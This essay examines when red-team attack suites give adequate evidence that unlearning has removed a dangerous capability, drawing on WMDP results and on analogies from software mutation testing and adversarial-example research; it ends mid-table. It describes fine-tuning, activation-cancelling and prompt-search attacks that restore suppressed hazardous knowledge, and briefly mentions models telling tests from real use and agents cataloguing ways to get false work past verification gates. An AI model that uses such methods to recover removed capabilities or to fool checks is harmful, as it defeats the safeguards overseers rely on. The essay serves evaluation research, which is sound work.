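# When a red-team attack suite is adequate evidence that a model's capability is gone

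## What it means for a capability to be gone, and why a failed attack is ambiguous

A large language model gets its abilities from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. That text includes virology papers and write-ups of software exploits, so a model can become able to help with tasks its developer doesn't want it to help with. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

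One possible safeguard is to remove the capability from the model. The usual way to check that the removal worked is to attack the model and see whether the capability comes back. The testers who play the attacker are called a red team. Their attacks, together with the settings, repetitions and budgets, make up an attack suite.

A capability is anything people can get a model to do, by any means within a stated limit of access and effort, whether or not the model does it by default. Without that limit, almost no capability would count as gone, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to do nearly anything it was ever able to do, given enough data and computing time.

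### Three states that look alike on a test

A model may fail to give a useful answer to a dangerous question for any of three reasons. It may have been trained to refuse, with its knowledge left intact. The capability may be suppressed, meaning that training has disrupted the model's ability to use its knowledge, so it gives wrong or garbled replies even though the weights still contain what it needs to answer well. Or the model may lack the capability altogether.

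The most common test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The conference version has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge closely related to weapons work but leave out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

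Li and colleagues used the test to measure their own removal method, RMU, on the small open model Zephyr-7B. Its biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. A biology score of 31.2% is still slightly above chance, because pure guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would land within about 2.4 points of 25% nineteen times in twenty. But the extra points need not reflect knowledge of biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and also scored a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

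A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed why in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared ordinary refusal training with two removal methods, RMU and NPO, on Zephyr-7B. They scored whichever option the model rated most probable, so a refusal could not hide an answer. Then they attacked all three resulting models. One attack fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on ten biology examples outside the removed topics. Another cancelled the directions that the safeguard had introduced in the model's internal activations.

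| Treatment of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology score before attack | After fine-tuning on ten examples | After cancelling directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |

Before the attacks, the treated models scored within two points of each other. The attacks showed that none of them had lost much of the capability, and that RMU, which was meant to remove it, was easier to reverse than the refusal training. These are 2024 results on a small model, but since then a method's name has remained a poor guide to the state of the model it produces.

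For real absence, the strictest standard compares the treated model with one that never saw the material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this. Approximate unlearning, in their definition, requires

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the treated model, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch without the data to forget, $\mathcal{L}$ is the spread of models that the randomness of training produces, Dist is some measure of distance, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. By this standard WMDP does not measure unlearning at all, since it names no exact set of data to forget. Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of capability suppression.

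The definition is clean, but it doesn't quite cover what a safety tester needs to know, because a model that never saw the dangerous material may still be dangerous. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. Matching the retrained model is therefore good evidence that the dangerous material left no trace, but weaker evidence that nobody can get the dangerous behaviour out.

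### How developers try to remove a capability

Unlearning, in the looser sense most of the field uses, is further training that aims to make a finished model lose particular knowledge or skills. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training on the unwanted text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. RMU's training objective has one term that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and another that keeps its activations on ordinary text where they were, but neither term deletes anything.

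The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient ascent does not delete much either. After unlearning, the model's internal activations for the "forgotten" text form a separate cluster, far from the cluster for similar text that the model never saw. If the model had lost the material, the two should look alike. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a related mathematical argument that training can push the information visible in the output close to zero, while the amount left in the hidden layers has a lower bound that does not depend on the output stage.

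In training for tamper resistance, the developer trains a capability away while simulating an attacker, perturbing the model in ways that would bring the capability back and training against those perturbations too. This is hard to do without badly damaging the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight removal methods. TAR, a method of this type, held up best by a wide margin, reaching only 36% on the biology questions after the strongest attack. But its score for conversation fell from 0.78 to 0.12. A model that can barely write a sentence will also fail a biology test, so it's hard to give TAR much credit for the low biology score.

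Data filtering keeps the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text they had screened with a keyword list and, in one variant, a small classifier. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times what the competing safeguards withstood. I think a milder test is more telling.

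Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contained almost no biology, quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Harmless text can expose knowledge a model already has but can't supply what is missing, so this result is among the most direct evidence in the literature of the difference between suppressed and absent knowledge.

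Even models trained on filtered data answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant paper's abstract in the prompt. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

Unlearning has improved since. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned treated models on four fifths of the removed material and tested them on the remaining fifth. The model treated with RMU rose from 28.7% to 54.6% on the cybersecurity questions, close to the untreated model's 57.6%. The model treated with their best combination of methods rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%. The smaller rise could mean that the capability is nearly gone, or only that the defence suits this one attack.

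### Who can attack, and how

An input-space attack changes only the model's input. The attacker may rephrase the question, add worked examples, or use a program to search for a string of characters that elicits the answer. A tampering attack changes the model's weights or internal activations, and fine-tuning is the most common kind.

Which of these attacks someone can use depends on their access to the model. Someone using an API, the interface through which a company sells use of its model, controls only the inputs. A fine-tuning customer can also change the weights indirectly by submitting training examples, subject to any checks the company runs. Someone who has the weights can do all of this and edit activations, without being monitored. This includes anyone who downloads an open model or steals the weights of a closed one. Tampering is also getting easier, which *TamperBench* (2026)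 attributes to cheap fine-tuning methods and to techniques that remove a model's refusals directly.

Whether a capability counts as gone can depend on the attacker's access to the model. Circuit breaking had cut one Llama model's biology score from 70% to 26%. Che and colleagues then ran five input-space and six tampering attacks on that model. The best input-space attack raised the score to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise states that suppression holds against outsiders under standard conditions, but only true forgetting would hold against someone with the weights.

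The developer of a closed model still has reason to test it with tampering attacks. Che and colleagues found that the success of fine-tuning attacks tended to track, and usually exceeded, that of the best input-space attacks on the same model. Tampering therefore gives some warning that prompts nobody has found yet could elicit the capability.

### What a failed attack leaves open

One successful attack shows that the capability is present, provided the attack did not put it there. Fine-tuning on virology papers, for example, may teach the model virology. Ren and colleagues describe evidence that attacks on the numerical form of a prompt can produce answers that the model never learned. The natural control is to run the same attack on a never-taught comparator, a similar model trained without the material. Łucki and colleagues dealt with the problem by fine-tuning on ten examples from outside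 the removed topics, which were too few and too unrelated to teach the answers.

When every attack fails, either the capability is absent or the attacks were too weak, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. A suite's detection power is its chance of recovering a capability that is still there. A suite with a detection power of 30% will fail 70% of the time on a model that still has the capability.

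Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated prompt search, to attack a larger model after unlearning with RMU. GCG broke the untreated model in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours the treated model still produced gibberish. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. Both results suggested that the knowledge was gone. Łucki and colleagues then adapted the prompt search's objective to RMU and got Zephyr-7B back to 53.9%. Reading answers from its activations got them only 31.8%, even though the same weights yielded 64.7% once they cancelled the right directions, so this method had also missed knowledge the model still had.

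CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Software engineers had the same argument at a NATO conference in 1969. Alan Perlis held that a number of well-chosen test cases would fully solve the testing problem, and that the difficulty was finding them. Edsger Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," according to the exchange reproduced in *CbyC and unit testing*, a mailing-list post.

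Dijkstra's reason, in the manuscript *EWD268*, was that there are far too many possible inputs for a sample to rule out bugs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that if a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all. This is impractical for a language model, since Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. Dijkstra preferred to prove a program correct from its text, but this cannot currently be done for language models because, according to Ren and colleagues, no theory yet guarantees that unlearning has removed anything.

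### Testing the tests

Testers have an answer to Dijkstra, and a University of Washington lecture slide from 1997 puts it bluntly: the remark is accurate but "largely immaterial". The aim is confidence, and the useful question is whether testing can become more rigorous. One way to make it so is to test the tests. Take a program that sets a bus fare, where children under 12 pay 2 and everyone else pays 5:

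```
def fare(age):
    if age < 12:
        return 2
    return 5
```

An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. A simple one requires every line to run at least once. Coverage is the share of listed items, here lines of code, that the tests exercise. Suppose the only test of this function checks that an 8-year-old pays 2. The test runs two of the three lines inside the function, so line coverage is 67%. Adding a second test, which checks that a 40-year-old pays 5, raises coverage to 100% and satisfies the criterion.

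But coverage shows only that the tests ran a line, and they could still miss a fault in it. Tests that ran every line but never checked the fare would also score 100%. To find out which faults the tests detect, the tester makes mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each, and runs the tests on them.

| Change in the mutant | Tests at ages 8 and 40 | With a third test at age 12 |
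|---|---|---|
| Child fare is 3 | Detected | Detected |
| Adult fare is 6 | Detected | Detected |
| `age > 12` | Detected | Detected |
| `age <= 12` | Missed | Detected |
| `age <= 11` | Undetectable | Undetectable |

The mutation score is the number of mutants that the tests detect, divided by the number that any test could detect. If ages are whole years, the last mutant charges everyone the right fare, so no test could detect it and it isn't counted. The two tests score 3 out of 4 despite their perfect coverage, and the missed mutant shows that neither test checks the boundary at age 12. Adding a test there raises the score to 4 out of 4. How well coverage or mutation score predicts the discovery of real faults is a separate question, which software researchers have studied at length.

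Both ideas apply to attack suites. Coverage is the share of known kinds of attack that the suite includes. A mutant corresponds to a planted capability, which someone has deliberately hidden in a test model and knows is still there. The share of planted capabilities that a suite recovers estimates its detection power.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, any test that tries age 12 will reveal the program's mistake, whereas training hides a suppressed capability, and developers may have designed that training to resist the tester's own attacks. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until a particular suite finds nothing makes that suite worse at detecting the capability, even though its coverage hasn't changed. Second, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which a bus-fare program can't do.

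Attackers also choose their inputs. A fault triggered by one input in a billion may never affect the passengers on a bus, because nobody is looking for it. But someone who wants to recover a removed capability will look for such an input, can copy whatever worked for others, and needs to succeed only once.

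## What software testing found about coverage, mutation scores and real faults

Software researchers have argued since the 1970s about how to tell a thorough test suite from a weak one, and since the 1990s they have checked their answers against real faults. In hundreds of cases, they knew that a fault was present and could count how many test suites found it. Red-teaming mostly lacks such cases, so the software results help with judging attack suites.

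### The idea of an adequate test

In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked when passing a test justifies trusting a program. They set two conditions on the rule a tester uses to choose tests. The rule is reliable if the program either passes every set of tests the rule allows or fails every one. It is valid if, whenever the program contains a fault, at least one allowed set exposes it. When a rule meets both conditions, a program that passes any one allowed set is correct.

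Practical rules are rarely both valid and reliable. Suppose the programmer of the bus-fare function wrote `age <= 12` by mistake, so that 12-year-olds pay the child fare. Tests at ages 8 and 40 satisfy the rule that every line must run, and so do tests at ages 12 and 40, but only the second set exposes the fault. The rule is therefore valid for this fault but not reliable. A tester could make the rule reliable by requiring a test at age 12, but only after guessing where the fault was.

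*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an adequacy criterion back to Goodenough and Gerhart. Later criteria provide less than Goodenough and Gerhart had asked for. They measure how thorough a test suite is but don't establish how much a given degree of thoroughness is worth.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed mutation testing in 1978. The method depends on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers make small mistakes, so a faulty program is usually only a few small changes away from a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to catch small faults will also catch larger ones. If real mistakes were mostly large and strange, mutants would be poor imitations of them. If small and large faults were not coupled, a perfect mutation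 score would be no evidence that the tests could catch a missing feature or a wrong algorithm. Much of the later research measures how well these assumptions hold.

### Why nobody can find all the equivalent mutants

Testers call a mutant that no test could detect, such as `age <= 11` in the fare function, an equivalent mutant. In a three-line function it is easy to spot, but no algorithm can spot every equivalent mutant in every program. The reason fits in another short function:

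```
def g(x):
    run(Q)
    return x        # the mutant returns x + 1
```

Here `Q` can be any program. If `Q` eventually stops, the original returns `x` and the mutant returns `x + 1`, so a single test can distinguish them. If `Q` runs forever, neither version returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. An algorithm that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

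Some equivalent mutants are easy to identify because they compile to the same machine code as the original. In *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants*, Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2018) count the rest as one of the main burdens of mutation testing, because people have to inspect them by hand.

Researchers can't do that for thousands of mutants, so they take a shortcut. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) used a very large pool of tests to decide which mutants were equivalent. This can make the tests look better than they are, because a mutant too subtle for any test in the pool is dropped from the calculation when it should count as a miss. A tester with an undetected mutant is in much the same position as a red team whose attacks have all failed.

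### Running a line is not checking it

The survey *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) gives four conditions for a test to detect a fault. The test must run the faulty code, the code must put the program into a wrong internal state, the error must reach the output, and something must flag the output as wrong. Full coverage guarantees only the first condition, while detecting a mutant requires all four, which is the main argument for preferring mutation scores to coverage.

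*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a small calculator that starts at 0. Its only test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. The test runs every line, so coverage is 100%. But if someone deletes the addition code, the calculator stays at 0, which is also even, and the test still passes.

They then repeated this on 14 open-source Java projects, emptying one function at a time and rerunning the tests that had covered it. In projects with unit tests, which each run one small piece of code, the tests missed the deletion for 11% of the covered functions on average. In projects with system tests, which run the whole program and check the end result, they missed it for 35% on average, and in one project for 71%. An attack on a language model resembles a system test because it runs the entire model and checks only the final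 answer.

Better coverage measures try to count only what the tests check. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) examines tests that compare two runs of a program. In its example, a function that computes the distance between two numbers wrongly adds 1 when the first number is not the larger. Swapping the inputs exposes the fault, because the answer changes when it shouldn't. Adding the same constant to both inputs never does, because any error is the same in both runs. Yet the two kinds of test can reach the same line coverage.

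Ba and colleagues therefore count only the code that one run executes and the other doesn't. Across five methods for testing databases, compilers and logic solvers, this code overlapped with the eventual fix for 50 of 64 bugs. When they used this measure instead of ordinary coverage to guide the search for new tests, they found 41% more bugs. So coverage can predict faults fairly well when it counts something close to what the tests compare.

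### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

According to Papadakis and colleagues, James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche compared the share of mutants that test suites detected with the share of real faults they detected in 2005, using a C program of about 5,000 lines with 38 known real faults. The two shares were similar. Faults that people had planted by hand were much harder to detect than the real ones, so results on planted faults understated how well the suites detected real ones. In 2011, two other researchers found only a weak relation between mutant and real-fault detection using the same program and faults, but a single program is too little evidence to settle the question.

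*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reported a larger test, using 357 real faults from five Java programs. When developers fix a fault, they usually add or strengthen a test that would have caught it. Just and colleagues compared each suite before and after that change. If mutants imitate real faults well, the improved suite should detect more mutants, and it did for 73% of the faults. They also ran automatically generated suites and found a moderate to strong correlation between detecting mutants and detecting the real fault. This correlation held when they accounted for coverage, and it was stronger than the correlation between coverage and detecting the real fault.

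Some of the remaining faults, such as two arguments in the wrong order, are small mistakes, but the mutation tool had no rule that produced them. Others, such as a wrong choice of algorithm, don't fit the assumption that faults are small mistakes, because they are unlike anything a one-line change can produce.

The choice of tool also affects the mutation score. In 2017 Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues compared four tools that generate mutants for Java and found large differences in how well tests designed to detect each tool's mutants also detected real faults. A mutation score of 90% from one tool is therefore not comparable to the same score from another.

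### The trouble with suite size

A bigger test suite detects more mutants and more real faults because it has more tests. Its mutation score and the number of real faults it finds would therefore rise together even if mutants had nothing to do with real faults. The table gives a hypothetical example with 200 test suites for a program with one fault. Half the suites have 10 tests and half have 100, and each has either a lower or a higher mutation score. The table shows how many suites in each group found the fault.

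| Suites | Lower mutation score | Higher mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 100 tests | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 32 of 100 (32%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Across all 200 suites, a higher score seems to double the chance of finding the fault, and the correlation is 0.36. Among suites of the same size, the score makes no difference, so suite size is a confounder here.

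In a 2014 study, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five Java projects, at fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, and compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it detected. The correlation was moderate to strong across all sizes, but ranged from negligible to moderate among suites of the same size. All the faults were mutants, so the study didn't test whether coverage predicts real faults, although it is often quoted as showing that it doesn't.

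Papadakis and colleagues repeated the exercise with mutation scores and real faults (68 from four C programs and 231 from five Java programs). When suite size varied randomly, most correlations between mutation score and finding the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. When size was held fixed, they dropped to between about 0.05 and 0.20 in both languages. They concluded that most of the apparent link came from suite size.

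In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that this conclusion is wrong for two reasons. Their co-authors include Holmes and Just, whose earlier studies had pointed in different directions.

One is statistical. Take a fault in the Closure compiler for which the pool holds $N = 6{,}068$ tests, of which $K = 23$ detect the fault. A random suite of $n$ tests finds the fault with probability

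$$p = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For suites a tenth the size of the pool, $p$ is 0.91. Nearly every suite finds the fault whatever its mutation score, so the score has little left to explain. When one variable is a plain yes or no and the other follows a bell curve, the correlation between them cannot exceed

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} z_{1-p}^2\right)$$

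where $z_{1-p}$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $1-p$ of the area below it. The limit is 0.80 when half the suites find the fault, and 0.56 in the Closure example. The correlation that Chen and colleagues observed there was 0.31. By the usual rules of thumb that is weak, but it is more than half of what was possible. For 15% of the 231 Java faults the limit at this suite size was below 0.1, so no measure of test quality, however good, could have looked useful.

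The other objection is that trying to raise the mutation score can cause a suite to grow. Suppose a developer writes more tests to detect more mutants. In the imaginary table, the suite grows from 10 tests to 100 and the chance of finding the fault rises from 20% to 80%. The mutation score was useful because it prompted the developer to write the extra tests, but a comparison at fixed size leaves out that benefit. The same numbers fit both explanations, so correlations alone can't show which is right.

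To get around this problem, Chen and colleagues used each criterion separately to build test suites. They drew developers' tests at random and kept a test only if it raised coverage or, in a separate run, only if it detected a new mutant. They did this 100 times for each of the 231 faults and compared the results with random suites of the same size. Both criteria did better than random selection. Until coverage was complete, selecting by coverage worked at least as well per test as selecting by mutants. After that, no test could raise coverage further, but undetected mutants could still be used to find useful tests. The best approach at every size was to complete coverage first and then add tests that detected the remaining undetected mutants.

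This experiment is more persuasive than the correlations on either side because it resembles what testers do. It is also consistent with much of what Papadakis and colleagues found. When two suites differ in size, the better one may owe its success to having more tests rather than to its design.

### Most of the gain comes near the top

Papadakis and colleagues also ran an analysis that doesn't depend on correlations. For each suite size, they measured how much more often the tenth of suites with the highest mutation scores found the fault than suites of that size in general. The average gain was 46 percentage points for the C programs and 11 for the Java programs. For the top quarter of suites, the gains were only 18 and 8 points. These averages leave out faults for which the gain was not statistically significant, which were 9 of the 68 faults in C and 93 of the 231 in Java.

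A 1997 study of small Fortran and Pascal programs and a 2017 study of 61 faults in C programs also found that fault detection rose steeply only once the mutation score was already high. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, because the two C studies drew on the same collection of faults and the rise in Java was gentle. But there is a plausible reason to expect the pattern.

Very few mutants are relevant to a real fault. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues found that only 2% of the detectable mutants in their data reliably led testers to one. Papadakis and colleagues found that for half the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault, but about 99% of mutants behaved quite differently. If only 20 of 1,000 mutants are relevant, a suite can miss all 20 and still score 98%. Almost any test detects the easy mutants, so differences between mid-range scores mostly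 reflect how many easy mutants each suite detected.

One response is to choose the mutants more carefully. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues trained a program to predict which mutants were likely to lead to a real fault, using features of the code around each mutant. Tests aimed at the mutants it selected revealed 23% to 34% more faults than tests aimed at mutants chosen by simpler methods.

Chen and colleagues suggest a way to measure relevance directly. For a known fault $f$ and a mutant $g$, they estimate

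$$P(\text{a test detects } f \mid \text{the test detects } g)$$

A mutant's value is 1 if every test that detects it also detects the fault, and 0 if none of those tests does. The overall figure is the highest value among all the mutants, so irrelevant mutants can't lower it. This figure came close to the fault detection that the researchers had measured by laborious simulation.

### Neuron coverage

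Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code and the network's behavior depends on its weights. In 2017, "DeepXplore" introduced a tool for testing image classifiers and similar networks, and proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. Neurons are a network's small computing units, and neuron coverage is the share of them that at least one test input activates beyond a set threshold. Other researchers soon produced finer versions of this measure.

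Neuron coverage assumes that activating more neurons will expose more errors. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by building test suites to raise coverage. Those suites found fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and they pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers.

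The most likely explanation is that a neuron isn't much like a line of code. A line does one thing, and a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. A network spreads what it has learned across combinations of many neurons, so activating each neuron once reveals little about any particular ability. It therefore makes more sense for an attack suite to cover the kinds of attack than the parts of the model.

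### Two tests from 2026

Most of these studies used faults made by human programmers. Hamidi and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria also work on code written by language models. Five models, most of them small or cheap, wrote 233,300 solutions to standard Python exercises, and 73,785 of these were faulty. Hamidi and colleagues discarded the 43,272 faults that were easy to find, then kept the one that was hardest to find for each exercise and model, which left 6,066. They also had a language model write the tests, and built suites from those tests that reached the highest achievable coverage or mutation score.

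| Criterion that the suite satisfied | Faults that changed the program's output in some test |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

But the tests reported only about 1% to 2% of the faults. In the other cases where the program's output was wrong, the test's expected output was wrong too. The model that wrote the tests had been shown the faulty program, and it tended to base the expected outputs on what the program did rather than on what the exercise required. When Hamidi and colleagues gave the model only the task description, the detection rate of the mutation-based suites rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%.

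The figures are low partly because the study kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the tests could trigger. That selection is a weaker explanation for the gap between triggering a fault and reporting it. A red team can have the same problem if an attack recovers the dangerous knowledge but the scoring rule fails to recognise it.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) planted defects to test something closer to a safety evaluation. In this project, AI agents write software that checks the answers of logic solvers, and a series of automatic gates accepts or rejects the agents' work. Philipp assumed that an agent might cheat. The agent coordinating the others wrote a list of ways to get false work accepted, and Philipp tried each one on the real gates.

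| Target of the planted defects | Planted | Accepted by the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 5 | 0 |
| Translation into solver queries | 39 | 0 |
| Protection of agreed specifications | 3 | 2 |
| Scan for hidden shortcuts in proofs | 4 | 2 |
| Detection of tests that check nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The gates stopped 47 of 61 defects, or 77%. That overall score was misleading because the mathematical checks stopped every defect they were tested on, while the ordinary scripts around them let through 14 of 17. Adding more defects of the kind the proof checker already caught would have raised the score without making the system safer.

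After repairs, the gates stopped every attack in the catalogue. Philipp treats this result cautiously because the repairs were designed for that catalogue. An early repair to the code that prints the verdict had already failed against two new variants from an outside reviewer. Philipp had first wanted AI agents to invent attacks freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. The tests therefore relied on a fixed catalogue, which cannot include attacks that nobody thought of.

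### What carries over to attack suites

Measuring coverage is most useful while a suite still has gaps. A suite with no fine-tuning attack can't reveal a capability that only fine-tuning brings back, just as a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, choosing each additional test to fill such a gap worked as well as any other way of choosing it. Once a suite includes every known kind of attack, coverage no longer distinguishes a strong suite from a weak one, so a developer's report that every kind failed is little evidence of how hard anyone tried.

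Detection of planted faults is the better predictor of whether a test suite will find real ones. The raw correlation between the two was moderate to strong. Where there was a clear difference at equal suite size, the best-scoring suites found the real fault 11 to 46 percentage points more often than the average suite. For attack suites, the closest equivalent to size is the budget of computing time, attempts and staff hours. A suite with ten times the budget will probably recover more planted capabilities whatever attacks it contains. This makes it better at detection, but doesn't show that its attacks are well chosen. To show that, the red team has to compare suites on the same budget.

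The software results also suggest how to use the score. A rise from 40% to 60% may come entirely from easy cases, so the planted capabilities should include hard ones, and the red team should examine any that its attacks missed. It should report results separately for each way of hiding a capability, since an average can mask a complete failure on one of them. It should also check whether the planted capabilities resemble real ones. For this, it could easily adapt the measure from Chen and colleagues by calculating what share of the attacks that recover a planted capability also recover one that a developer tried to remove but that was later found to remain.

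None of these studies found a mutation score above which a program could be presumed free of faults, so estimating what remains undiscovered takes other methods. The correlations may also not be as strong for red-team suites, because the programmers in these studies weren't trying to hide their mistakes from the tests. A developer who trains a model against known attacks is, in effect, hiding any remaining capability from a suite that uses them. The suite's score on planted capabilities will then overstate its power to find real ones, unless the planted capabilities were also trained to withstand those attacks.

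## How earlier claims of robustness fell to attacks designed for them

Research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, has the longest record of defences that looked strong and later failed. The defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. From the mid-2010s, researchers published many such defences and reported that known attacks rarely beat them. Other researchers then retested these defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The adaptive attacks beat defences that the earlier attacks had not, which showed how much the original tests had missed.

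Most of these studies report accuracy under attack, which is the share of test pictures the classifier still labels correctly when the attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. The usual test sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

### A search with nothing to follow

A typical attack alters a picture in many small steps:

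$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{normalize}(\nabla L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture after $i$ steps, $y$ is the correct category, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and Proj brings the picture back within the limit. If the gradient is zero, the picture never changes and the attack fails, even if a very similar picture would fool the classifier.

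Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains one network to imitate the probabilities that another network produces. The developer raises a setting called the temperature during training, then returns it to 1 for use. Its developers reported that the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the success rate fell steadily as they raised the temperature, from 91% at 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, which looks like good evidence that the defence works.

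Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a different explanation. Training at a temperature of 100 makes the network's raw scores nearly 100 times larger. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 3 for "seven" and 0 for "one", which converts to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. With scores of 300 and 0, the network still answers "seven", but the probability of "one" is about $10^{-130}$, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack can't use it to work out how to change the picture.

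Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every picture when they searched using the raw scores instead of the probabilities. By raising the temperature, the defence had mostly hidden the gradient, and it made the attack only a little harder. The average alteration they needed, measured as a distance between pictures, rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

Other groups tried to detect altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) beat all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on this idea. Six did much worse than their developers believed, even against an attack not designed to avoid detection. When Carlini and Wagner tailored an attack to each detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as digits.

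One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of digits when the attacker ignored it. An attack designed to evade it succeeded every time and altered the images only about 10% more. Another detector ran each image through the network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time, and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to this detector failed, with 60% of the altered images still caught. They found that their loss function was hard to optimize, replaced it, and then got 98% of images past the detector. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could truthfully have reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack.

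### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design denied the attacker a useful gradient without removing the weakness.

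A defence can deny an attacker a useful gradient by including a step that isn't smooth. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero. Other defences alter the picture at random before classifying it, and a gradient calculated for one random change may mislead the attacker about the next. Others pass the picture through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

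Each of these obstacles has a workaround. To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding to get the classifier's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. For defences that make random changes, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They beat six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

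| Defence | Accuracy under attack that developers reported | Accuracy under tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
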